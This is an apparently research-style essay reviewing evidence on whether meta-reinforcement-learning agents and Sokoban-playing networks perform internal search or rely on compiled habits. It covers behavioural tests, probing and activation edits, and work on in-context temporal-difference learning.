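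Left leads to room A with probability 0.75 and to room B with probability 0.25, and right does the reverse. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The good room changes at random between episodes of ten rounds, but the transition probabilities never change.

Rounds with a rare transition help distinguish a simple value learner from a planner. Suppose the agent goes left, ends up in room B and wins. A simple value learner credits the action it took, so it becomes more likely to go left again. A planner reasons that B is probably the good room and that right usually leads there. If it initially considered both rooms equally likely to be good, it now gives B a 90% chance, so it expects to win 66% of the time by going right and 34% by going left.

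| What happened after going left | Value learner leans towards | Planner chooses | Four-line rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A (common), win | Left | Left | Left |
| Room B (rare), win | Left | Right | Right |
| Room A (common), loss | Right | Right | Right |
| Room B (rare), loss | Right | Left | Left |

The network's choices showed the pattern expected of a planner, although Wang and colleagues had trained it with a model-free algorithm. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) later proposed that the prefrontal cortex is a network of this kind and that dopamine trains it by model-free learning. Among other things, they wanted to explain why dopamine signals in animals reflect knowledge of a task's structure.

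But the rule in the last column of the table matches the planner's column without any planning. The rule is just a list of which way to go after a win or a loss in each room. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already made this objection with simulated agents. In their main version of the task, common transitions had probability 0.8 and the good room changed every 50 rounds. One agent, "reward-as-cue", used model-free learning to find the best action after each combination of room and result, and arrived at the four-line rule. Another, "latent-state", kept a running estimate of which room was good and followed a fixed mapping from that estimate to an action.

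The reward-as-cue agent is fairly easy to expose, because only the last round affects its choice, while a planner's choice also depends on earlier rounds. The latent-state agent is much harder to expose. Like the planner's, its choices depended on several past rounds, with older rounds gradually mattering less, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting models to 100,000 simulated rounds, but they warn that real data sets are smaller and that no fitted model is likely to match a subject's strategy exactly.

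In the version that Wang and colleagues used, a latent-state agent can play optimally by keeping one running tally. It adds 1 for a win in A or a loss in B, subtracts 1 for a loss in A or a win in B, and chooses A when the total is positive. A result from either room changes the odds that A is the good room by the same factor of nine, so exploring has no extra value and optimal play requires no look-ahead.

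Long training makes such habits more likely. Akam and colleagues point out that people typically play about 200 rounds after being told how the task works, which leaves little time to discover a shortcut. A meta-RL network gets no explanation and trains for much longer with the same transition probabilities. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the objection in their 2016 paper and suspect their network does work this way. They thought more diverse training might produce something closer to explicit planning.

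Li and Mattar (2022) tested this suspicion in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* by training recurrent networks on the task and fitting several kinds of model to their choices. The model-based and latent-state families fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model's predicted choice probabilities were consistent with the networks' from round to round. With more training, the networks moved further towards the latent-state solution. This is fairly direct evidence that the networks' planner-like choices in this task come from a habit over beliefs.

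The same ambiguity affects experiments on animals. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) recorded 181,323 rounds from 18 mice for *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, but couldn't separate model-based learning from hidden-state inference by behaviour alone. To do that, they had to measure dopamine. A reward in one place lowered the dopamine response to the other place on the next round, as expected if the mice were tracking a single hidden fact about which place was good.

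A statistical artefact can also make a plain value learner look partly model-based. An agent that already prefers the better action will probably repeat it whatever happens, and that action also produces more wins after common transitions and more losses after rare ones. Akam and colleagues showed this effect in simulations. In their main task, it disappeared when the analysis also accounted for whether the last choice was the better one.

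Akam and colleagues suggest reversing the transitions occasionally, so that left sometimes leads mostly to B. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task with these reversals. They break the link between where a reward occurred and which action to take next, so the reward-as-cue rule fails. But a network trained on many reversals could track two hidden facts, which room is good and where left usually leads, and learn the right action for each of the four combinations. A network trained without reversals could fail even if it plans, because its model of the transitions might be fixed.

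### Exploration from a greedy objective

Exploration can look more purposeful than switching after a loss, because the agent gives up reward now for information it can use later. In the oracle bandit, an eleventh arm gives little reward but identifies the best of the other ten, and the network of Wang and colleagues learned to pull it first. That pull yields 0.85 less on average than an ordinary arm would. Over five pulls, however, the strategy averages 20.55, while trying the ordinary arms one by one until the best turns up averages only 11.

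A planner could compare total rewards and decide to pull the oracle first, then the arm it points to. A precomputed policy could follow the same two steps without making that comparison. So a first pull that gives up immediate reward shows that exploration was worthwhile during training, but not that the agent calculated its value.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, studied what an agent needs in order to explore when its training objective contains no bonus for exploration. They call this objective greedy because it rewards only exploitation, though the full set-up still counts reward from later episodes. They proposed three conditions: the same task must recur for a while, the agent must remember its past, and training must give credit for delayed benefits. They then removed each condition in turn.

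Their agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from recent history. In one experiment it played a three-armed bandit whose payouts stayed the same for a block of episodes. Each block had a $1/n$ chance of ending after each episode, so blocks lasted $n$ episodes on average. They scaled the scores so that random play scores 0 and an oracle that always knows the best arm scores 1.

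- With an average block length of 30, the agent scored 0.70, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. With an average length of 1, it scored 0.04, which is indistinguishable from chance.
- Shortening its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units of its input) to 64 reduced its score from 0.70 to 0.55. At 32 tokens the score fell to about zero. A memory of 256 tokens did at least as well as the longest one.
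- When training stopped giving credit for reward in later episodes, the agent still explored the bandit and did about as well as before.

The first two results don't help identify a mechanism. If the task keeps changing, information about it soon becomes useless, and a planner without memory can't use what it has learned. Any agent would do worse under these conditions, whether it planned or not.

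The third result is more useful, because it shows that an agent can explore even though training never rewarded it for a delayed benefit. In the two-pull game, an agent that accurately predicted only the next reward would expect 0.55 from the known arm and 0.50 from the unknown one, so it would pull the known arm. If its predictions varied with accidental details of its history, it would sometimes rate the unknown arm higher and try it. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that their network does something like this, which they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. They say that their evidence for the mechanism is empirical and that they have no theory to establish it. The agent's choices did become less varied as it gained experience. However, the experimenters filled its memory with random play before each test, so some of the early variety may reflect the different histories.

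Delayed credit mattered more in Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Removing the credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41. We would expect this drop if useful exploration takes several coordinated steps, but a network can also learn those steps as a habit.

The conditions under which an agent explores are more informative than whether it explores at all. If the known arm in the two-pull game yields 0.60, a planner never tries the unknown arm first, while a Thompson sampler does so 40% of the time. A test can use such differences by changing the conditions that determine whether exploration is worthwhile.

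### One more pull

The length of the game is one of these conditions. With one pull left, the unknown arm is worth trying only if the known arm's payout $k$ is below 0.5. With two pulls left, the limit rises to 5/9, or about 0.556.

With three pulls, a win on the unknown arm makes it worth pulling again. For values of $k$ between 1/2 and 7/10, the best play after that first win is worth

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{3}k = \frac{7}{6} + \frac{k}{3}.$$

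After a first loss, the agent does best to pull the known arm twice, for $2k$. Each result has a probability of 1/2, so exploring is worth

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{7}{6} + \frac{k}{3}\right) + \frac{1}{2}(2k) = \frac{13}{12} + \frac{7k}{6}.$$

Pulling the known arm every time is worth $3k$. The two strategies are worth the same when $k = 13/22$, or about 0.591. With four pulls, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.616.

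Now suppose that a network trains only on two-pull games. The known arm's payout varies between games, and the network's inputs are this payout and the number of pulls left. The network then faces a game with three pulls and a known payout of 0.58. If it plans using the new number of pulls, it tries the unknown arm, because exploring has an expected total payout of 1.76, compared with 1.74 for staying. If it uses a rule compiled for two pulls, it stays with the known arm, because 0.58 is above that rule's threshold of 0.556.

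This is a better test than the previous two, because a planner and a simple compiled rule make opposite choices. But a planner can fail it. If the network has learned to look exactly two pulls ahead, it will calculate 1.12 for exploring and 1.16 for staying, and so stay, as the compiled rule does. The network may also be unable to interpret a "3" in that input, since the number of pulls at the start was always 2 in training. Wang and colleagues gave their bandit networks the number of the current pull, but every game in a given experiment had the same length, so training did not reward those networks for learning how to adjust their play to a longer game.

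Training on games of many lengths would not solve this, because a compiled rule could still pass by learning a higher limit for longer games. It may even pass at a length that was not in training. A network that trained on two and four pulls and fitted a straight line between the limits would use 0.586 for three pulls, so it would correctly explore at a payout of 0.58. One that trained on one and two pulls and extended the line would use 0.611. It would also explore at 0.58, but it would wrongly explore at 0.60, where staying is worth 1.80 and exploring only 1.78. Testing several payouts on both sides of the correct limit would expose the second network but could easily miss the first.

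The small margins also make mistakes hard to interpret, because an imperfect planner or an imperfect rule could get a choice wrong when the options differ by only 0.02. A bigger change in the number of pulls gives a clearer result. With 100 pulls and a known payout of 0.58, always pulling the known arm wins 58 times on average, whereas trying the unknown arm ten times and then settling on whichever arm looks better wins about 64. A network that still doesn't explore has either failed to use the new length or is applying a rule that doesn't depend on it.

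The test thus has to be novel enough that training could not have supplied the answer, but familiar enough that the agent understands what has changed. One compromise is to vary the length and the payouts separately in training and to hold out certain combinations. (Another kind of change gives the agent extra time to compute before it acts, as researchers have done with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.)

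### Tasks outside the training distribution

A larger change is to replace the whole family of tasks. Wang and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training networks on one kind of two-armed bandit and testing them on others. In some kinds, the two payout chances added up to 1, so a bad result on one arm was evidence that the other was better. Networks trained on these linked arms did worse on independent arms, where that inference is wrong. Training on easy problems, with payout chances of 0.1 and 0.9, carried over well to a much wider range of linked arms, but training on hard problems, with chances of 0.4 and 0.6, carried over rather poorly.

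A planner with the same mistaken beliefs about the arms would have had the same trouble.

*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested larger shifts. In one set of tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on the edge. It trains on goals in one quarter of the circle and is tested on goals in another. Other tasks require simulated robots to run at new speeds, in a new direction or with a different body.

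The main score compares the agent with one that trains from scratch on the new task. A score of 1 means the two end up equally good, 0 means the agent does no better than an untrained network, and a negative score means it does worse. The tests covered RL² agents with frozen weights, RL² agents that went on training on the new task, and MAML, which always adapts by gradient steps.

| New tasks | RL², frozen | RL², still training | MAML |
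|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | −0.49 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Navigation with reward only near the goal | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Running at a new speed | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| From set speeds to running as far as possible | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Running with a different body | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The frozen agents adapted badly almost everywhere. VariBAD, a design that separates inferring the task from choosing actions, did no better when frozen, with scores between −0.20 and 0.27. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the frozen agents adapt over a few episodes while the others get a much larger budget. The results are still strong evidence that ordinary meta-RL training does not produce a general-purpose learning algorithm.

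A low score is weaker evidence against search. In the ordinary navigation task, the reward at every step shows how far away the goal is, so an agent that could freely search for better policies ought to improve, but the frozen RL² agents did worse than untrained ones. They probably went to places where goals had been during training. An agent that goes to the left edge when the goal is at the right edge ends up twice as far away as one that stays at the centre. But a planner that considered only destinations in its training quarter would make the same mistake. An agent can also score low because it competently pursues something other than the intended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

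MAML scored 0.00 in the second row, even though it contains an optimizer by design. It explored only in the direction it had learned, so it never found a reward to learn from. Failure on unfamiliar tasks therefore doesn't show that an agent has no optimizer.

### From recognizing tasks to learning them

The number of training tasks also affects what kind of adaptation a network learns. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied this number in a supervised setting. They made new tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with random mathematical transformations and shuffling the labels. A transformer saw a series of labelled images and had to predict the label of the next one, without any change to its weights.

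They measured how much its accuracy improved from its first prediction to its last, on both training tasks and new ones, and found three phases.

1. With few training tasks, the network memorized them. It did well on a familiar task from the first image, so further examples brought no improvement.
2. With more tasks, it improved over the series, but only on tasks it had met in training. It was using the examples to recognize the task.
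3. With still more tasks, it also improved on new transformations of the digits and on a different set of images. Reaching this phase took at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network.

After training on digits and seeing 99 examples of a new task, the network classified 62% of images of clothing correctly. A method that took ordinary gradient steps on the examples got 51%, and guessing among the ten classes would get about 10%. The network generalised less well to small colour photographs, classifying only 19% correctly.

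A network adapts within a task in both the second and third phases, so an experimenter who tested a meta-RL agent only on its training tasks couldn't tell whether it had learned to recognize those tasks or to learn new ones. The figure of 8,192 depends on the network and the tasks, so it doesn't carry over to meta-RL agents. The supervised network's task was also easier, because it received the correct answer after every prediction. A reinforcement learning agent sees only the result of the action it chose, has to decide what to explore, and may have to wait for the consequences.

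General learning also doesn't require a search over policies. A program can learn many new classification tasks by finding the most similar earlier image and copying its label. The experiment also shows how much architecture can matter. An LSTM reached only 25% on new digit tasks, compared with 74% for the transformer, and Kirsch and colleagues attribute the limits of such networks largely to how much they can keep in memory. A recurrent agent may therefore fail on new tasks because it has too little memory.

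### Larger agents

AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), is a much larger meta-RL agent that does adapt to many new tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained a transformer by reinforcement learning on a vast range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. Many of these tasks have hidden rules for what happens when two objects touch, so the agent has to experiment. With frozen weights, AdA adapted to held-out tasks about as quickly as people did, and it improved with larger networks, longer memory and a richer set of training tasks.

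This makes it very implausible that the agent relies on a stored list of answers. But the new tasks combine familiar kinds of objects and rules, so a policy could handle them with general habits. For example, it could bring together objects it hasn't yet combined, remember what happened, and repeat whatever led to a reward. AdA's results are still better evidence for search than results from a small bandit, because some of its tasks require several steps in the right order. How much better depends on how well an agent with good habits but no look-ahead would do on the same tasks, which we can't tell from the adaptation results alone.

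An agent's size alone is a poor guide to its abilities. The agent that Rentschler and Roberts trained in 2025 has 3 billion parameters, but in Frozen Lake it closed only about 55% of the gap between random play and always winning. In some runs it never found the goal, and in others it found one early by chance and stopped exploring. Its worst failures came from repeatedly walking into walls, which a planner wouldn't do unless it had a bad map. The agent also started as a pretrained language model, which makes it harder to tell which tasks are new to it, because its pretraining text may describe bandits and grid games.

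### A protocol for testing an agent

A judge who can only observe behaviour could proceed as follows.

1. **Find the disagreements in advance.** Choose a task small enough to solve exactly, and list situations in which a planner and the most plausible compiled rules would act differently. In the bandit, these would include several payouts on both sides of each limit. Write down the predictions before testing the agent.
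2. **Hold out combinations.** Vary the length of the game, the payouts and (where there are any) the transitions in training, so that the agent learns what each input means, but keep some combinations for the test. Include changes that should leave the best action as it was, to catch an agent that reacts to anything unfamiliar. Test longer games and new families of tasks separately, since an agent may fail those for lack of knowledge.
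3. **Train controls on the same tasks.** One group should consist of networks that map a belief state to an action in a single pass, with as much memory as the agent. Another should have a planner built in. A third should train on the held-out conditions as well, to check that a network of this kind can learn them at all. Each group needs many training runs, because results vary from run to run.
4. **Compare pass rates.** Suppose that 18 of 20 planning controls pass and 6 of 20 single-pass controls do. A pass is then three times as likely from a planner, which would raise a 10% estimate that the agent searches to 25%. A failure would lower it to under 2%, provided that the planning controls resemble the kind of planner the agent might contain.
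5. **Don't count similar tests as independent.** Three independent passes of this strength would raise the estimate from 10% to 75%. But a rule that copes with one new game length will probably cope with the next, so three changes of length may be worth little more than one. The single-pass controls are also only a sample of the ways to act without search, and a cleverer rule might pass where they fail.

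By this standard, planner-like choices in the two-step task or sensible exploration in a bandit should hardly change the estimate, since simple policies produce both. Success on held-out combinations should raise it moderately if the single-pass controls mostly fail. Raising it much further requires evidence about what the network computes between receiving an observation and choosing an action.

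## Looking for search inside the network

A planner does computation that a compiled rule doesn't, and researchers who can read and change a network's activations can look for this extra computation directly. They need to decide beforehand what would count as finding it, because activations contain a lot of information that researchers could mistake for planning.

### What would count as a search

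Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A plan is a sequence of future actions, so a network that has memorized a route has a plan. A search generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. For a network's activations, this definition suggests four requirements:

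1. The network encodes at least two candidate actions or plans before it chooses, either together or one after another.
2. It encodes an evaluation of each candidate, which depends on where that candidate would lead.
3. The choice depends on these evaluations.
4. If someone changes a candidate or its evaluation, the agent's behaviour changes as a search would predict.

In the two-pull game, a planner calculates that pulling the known arm twice is worth 1.10 and that trying the unknown arm first is worth 1.108. If a researcher found the first number in its activations and raised it by 0.01, the planner would start with the known arm. A network that works like the three-line table doesn't calculate these values, so a researcher couldn't change its choice this way.

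Meeting the fourth requirement alone isn't enough to show search. After a loss, the belief tracker estimates that the unknown arm has a 1/3 chance of winning. If someone changes this estimate to 2/3, the tracker pulls the unknown arm again, so the estimate controls the choice even though the tracker never computes the value of any plan.

### Why a successful probe proves little

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well on new data, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, though the network may not use it.

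Suppose a network plays the two-pull game like the table and has a memory of two numbers, $(x, y)$. They are $(0,0)$ at the start, $(1,0)$ after a win and $(0,1)$ after a loss. With perfect play, the expected winnings still to come are 1.108, 0.667 and 0.55 in these three situations. A linear probe can learn the formula

$$1.108 - 0.441x - 0.558y,$$

which gives all three values exactly. The probe seems to have found the network's estimate of its future winnings, but the network has never computed one. A linear probe could fit any other three numbers just as well.

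One safeguard is to train a second probe on the raw observations, to see how much of the work the probe is doing by itself. A stronger one is to change the activations and watch what the agent does. If $h$ is the vector of activations and $p$ is the direction that the probe uses for some answer, then $h \cdot p$ is the score for that answer. Taufeeque and colleagues replace $h$ with

$$h' = h + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,p,$$

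which is the smallest change that raises the score to at least $\alpha$. They tried this on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | Edits that changed behaviour as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Which way a box will move from a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which way the agent will move from a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
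| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

F1 measures accuracy, penalizing both false alarms and misses. The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but edits based on it almost never had the intended effect. Someone who saw only the middle column would think the network chooses a box and then acts on that choice.

A failed edit is also weak evidence, because the probe may have picked out the wrong part of the activations. For the agent's own moves, edits succeeded in 20.7% of cases, counting any change to an alternative direction as a success. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later raised this to 53.2% by editing individual activations identified without a probe. They found that the earlier probes had also given weight to activations that merely correlated with the plan.

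### A transformer that learns its way around

Fang and Rajan's *From Memories to Maps* (2025) is the most detailed study of how an agent adapts to new tasks in context. They trained three-layer transformers on two families of navigation tasks. The input is a record of another agent's exploration of one environment. Each token in the record holds the state, action, next state and reward for one step. A final query token gives the current state, and the network has to output the best action there.

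One family consists of open 5×5 grids with a reward on one square. The other consists of branching mazes up to seven levels deep, with a reward at the end of one branch. In a maze, the agent can stay, go back to the parent junction, or take the left or right branch.

Each state has a random code of ten numbers. Nearby states have similar codes, but the codes are new in every environment, so the network has to work out from the record how the states connect. The test grids had new reward locations as well as new codes, and the test maze was a full tree of 127 states, a shape that Fang and Rajan had left out of training.

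The network was trained by supervised learning, with the optimal action for each query as the correct answer. In the grids, it came close to the maximum return after a record containing just one reward, even from squares at least six moves away. Standard Q-learning agents, which learn a value for each action, did worse when trained to convergence on the same records.

The network also found shortcuts. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the network took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% expected by chance, and often went through squares that weren't in the record. Someone who saw only this behaviour might well have concluded that the network was planning on a map.

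### What the network does not use when it chooses

To test for standard model-free control, Fang and Rajan checked whether a linear probe on the query token could predict the value of the current state,

$$V(s) = \gamma^{d(s)},$$

where $d(s)$ is the number of moves to the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. In the grids it could, with high accuracy. But they had a control. They also trained a probe to predict the same formula with straight-line distance in place of the number of moves, and it was more accurate.

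From a square three columns and four rows away from the reward, the agent needs seven moves, but the straight-line distance is five. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the first formula gives 0.21 and the second 0.33. Since the agent can't move diagonally, the second number is the wrong value for choosing moves. Fang and Rajan concluded that the network encodes where the squares are, and that the probe could compute something like a value from those positions.

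In the mazes, the probe predicted values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't enough to guide an agent across the whole maze. These results make standard value learning unlikely, but they don't rule out every use of values. A network that compares moves needs a value for each move, and it could have these without linearly encoding the current state's value.

If the network planned a path when it chose an action, the query token would have to retrieve the steps between the current state and the reward. Fang and Rajan tested this in two ways, first by estimating how much each token in the record contributed to the score of the best action. Tokens near the current state and near the reward contributed a lot, while those in between contributed little.

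They then stopped the query token from attending to any part of the record that involved a particular state, one layer at a time. Blocking attention to the intermediate states hardly affected the network's choices. This is better evidence than the first test because it is an intervention. Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy is neither standard model-free learning nor model-based planning, whereas earlier work had inferred planning from the behaviour of meta-RL agents. They allow that other settings might produce more typical planning.

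The interventions on intermediate states affect only what the query token retrieves, though. The tokens in the record also attend to one another, independently of the query. A network could plan through that attention, and the query token could then retrieve the result.

### Results stored in the record

Fang and Rajan found that the network does much of its computation in the memory tokens. As these tokens pass through the layers, they come to hold results that were not in the original experience, and the query token uses these results to choose an action. Fang and Rajan describe this as caching intermediate computations in memory.

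In the grids, a probe could recover the column and row of the current square from the query token by the second layer, with a total error below one square. It could also recover the direction from that square to the reward. The tokens in the record contained both kinds of information too. Blocking the query's attention to tokens near the current square or the reward impaired performance only when done in the second layer, which suggests that the network compares the two positions there.

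In the proposed strategy, the network fits the states into a flat map by joining neighbouring steps, works out the direction to the reward, and moves that way. If the agent is in column 1, row 1 and the reward is in column 4, row 2, the direction is about 18 degrees from horizontal, so the agent moves sideways. This explains the shortcuts without assuming that the network compares routes. The strategy works because the grids are open. In a grid with inner walls, an agent that only followed this direction could get stuck.

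The mazes need a different strategy. Only six of the 127 states, those on the path from the root to the reward, require a left or right turn. From every other state except the reward, the best action is to go back to the parent. An agent that always went back would choose correctly in about 94% of states but end up at the root and never reach the reward.

According to Fang and Rajan, the network works backwards from the reward to the root and marks the tokens that lie on this path. When the query arrives, it looks for marked tokens that involve the current state. If there are any, it reads off which way to turn. Otherwise it goes to the parent. Several results support this account:

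- In the last layer, the network needed to attend only to tokens that involved the current state. Its choices were unaffected when the researchers hid everything else.
- A probe could tell from a token whether it lay on the path from root to reward.
- When the query could attend only to tokens that involved the current state and lay on the path, the network still chose correctly, whichever direction the recorded step went. When it could attend only to tokens off the path, performance dropped.
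- From one layer to the next, the probe's accuracy rose first for tokens nearest the reward and farthest from it, and only later for those in between, as one would expect if the network were joining up the path gradually.

The third result is the most convincing because it tests a prediction specific to the proposed mechanism. The evidence for the backward marking comes more from probes and attention patterns, so it is less certain.

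### Whether caching is search

The grid strategy represents a target and uses a formula to move towards it, much like Demski's guided missile. It is not a search, because it does not generate or compare candidate routes.

The maze strategy is closer to search. Working backwards from a goal is a standard way to search, and the network has to do it again for every maze because the codes and the reward location are new. But each state in a tree has only one parent, so only one path leads from the reward back to the root, and the network never has to choose between alternatives as it traces that path. A mark shows whether a step is on the path, which is a very limited kind of evaluation.

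It also seems misleading to describe the network as a stored set of answers. Training fixed a procedure for tracing paths, which the network applies to test mazes whose paths were not worked out during training. This still counts as amortization, but the mapping from record to action contains a fairly elaborate algorithm, and calling it a heuristic would understate how much it computes for each new task.

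A maze with loops would be a better test because, if two routes of different lengths led to the reward, the network would have to mark the shorter one. Researchers could then check whether both routes appear in the record's tokens at some layer, whether something there tracks their lengths, and whether changing it makes the agent take the longer route.

Fang and Rajan's training method also limits what their results imply about agents that learn from reward. The training supplied the optimal actions, so the network never had to discover good behaviour. It didn't explore either, because a fixed procedure based on random walks generated the records. A meta-RL agent that learns from reward has to decide what to find out, and search could be most useful for that decision. A three-layer network can also perform only a few successive steps of computation. But when Fang and Rajan trained a six-layer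 version on the mazes, the query still drew mainly on tokens near the current state and the reward.

### Sokoban networks

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from networks that are not meta-RL agents. In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on 900,000 of these levels by ordinary reinforcement learning, without building in a planner or a model of the game. The network's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. In their best version, three layers update this memory three times before each move. After a billion training steps, this version solved 99% of the ordinary test levels.

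Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The strict definition of a mesa-optimizer would exclude such a network if the imitation involved no search. In one test, they made their own network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level to see whether it could use the extra time. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. An ordinary LSTM, whose memory has no spatial layout, did not improve.

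A rule that gives its answer in a single pass gains nothing from waiting, so a benefit from waiting is better evidence of planning than adaptation alone is. But a set of heuristics that takes several steps to settle on an answer would also benefit.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself by training probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe used only the memory for that square and far outperformed a probe on the raw observation. The predictions for the whole board formed mostly connected routes from boxes to targets.

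These routes improved over time. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra updates. In some levels the network first produced an obvious but unworkable route and then replaced it with a longer one, which suggests it was evaluating its plans.

To test whether the routes affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then edited the agent's memory to discourage the short route and to suggest the first step of the long one. When the routes were for the agent itself, the edits made it take the long one in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. When the routes were for a box, the edits worked in 56% to 81% of cases. Random edits of similar size worked in at most 34%.

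The network therefore has a plan and acts on it. It was less clear at that point whether the network searches for the plan, because the evidence that it evaluates plans consisted of examples. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded, with low confidence, that a similar network doesn't search. They couldn't find a value for each plan or a mechanism for comparing plans. The thinking time a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

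The researchers did find that the network sometimes gains extra computation time by walking in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Its plan improved by 0.96 points of F1 per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing an early push that blocks the rest of the level.

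### How the plan is built

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went further by examining the weights. They found that the network stores its plan in individual "path channels". Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number means that a box (or the agent) will move from that square in the channel's direction. The network builds its plan from these channels roughly as follows:

1. It activates possible moves next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
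2. It extends these into longer routes, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode which square each move leads to.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and can erase it. Another route can then take its place.
4. If two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

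In one level, a box could take two equally good routes, right then down or down then right. Both were active at first, and within two steps the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. In another experiment, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The group found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained independently.

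This meets the four requirements fairly well. The network represents competing routes, obstacles and targets change the strength of each route, the network selects the strongest one, and interventions have the predicted effects. It also overturns the tentative conclusion of 2024, which was partly due to the difficulty of detecting the comparison between routes with probes.

The evaluation is the weakest part. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, but the strength of a route does not fall with its length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. But breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, also finds a shortest route by exploring outwards and stopping when it first reaches the goal. It would be odd to say that breadth-first search isn't a search just because it doesn't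 compare the total penalties of different routes.

Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and that this settles whether such agents exist. There is good evidence that the network searches. But a mesa-optimizer must also represent an objective, and it is harder to say whether the strength of a route counts as representing one.

### What carries over to meta-RL

The Sokoban results show that reinforcement learning can produce search in a recurrent network without anyone building it in. This undermines any general argument that training on reward yields only compiled rules. The results don't show how often this happens, and Sokoban is an unusually favourable case because the network's memory has the same layout as the board and its connections link neighbouring squares, just as moves do. Many meta-RL agents use an LSTM without this layout, and that kind of network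 gained nothing from extra time in Guez and colleagues' experiment.

A Sokoban player can see the whole level and has nothing to learn from reward while playing, so it can use its memory to calculate. A meta-RL agent also needs its memory to keep track of what it has learned about the task. Once it has explored a maze, though, it is in much the same position as the Sokoban player, so the second episode of a maze task seems a better place to look for search than a bandit task.

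The test with extra time needs care in meta-RL because the agent receives its last action and reward as inputs. A Sokoban network can safely receive the same picture several times, but a meta-RL agent may treat a repeated action and reward as new evidence. For example, after one loss on the unknown arm, the belief tracker's estimate is 1/3, and repeating that loss during a "thinking" step lowers it to 1/4. The agent would need a separate signal for waiting, and training with that signal. Otherwise, a change in its behaviour could be due to false evidence rather than further thought.

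### Learning algorithms in a forward pass

A network could also contain an optimizer that doesn't plan, such as a learning algorithm that adjusts parameters held in the network's activations. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) investigated this possibility for value estimates. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates how much reward will follow each state. It adjusts the estimate for one state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

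They first proved what a transformer can do. With suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer carries out one TD update on the whole record of $n$ steps:

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top \phi_j\right)\phi_j.$$

Here $\phi_j$ is a list of numbers describing the state at step $j$, $R_{j+1}$ is the reward that follows, and $w_l^\top \phi_j$ is the estimated value of that state after $l$ layers. The expression in brackets is the error in this estimate, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The $w_l$ are implicit in the transformer's activations and change from layer to layer, unlike the transformer's own weights, which stay fixed.

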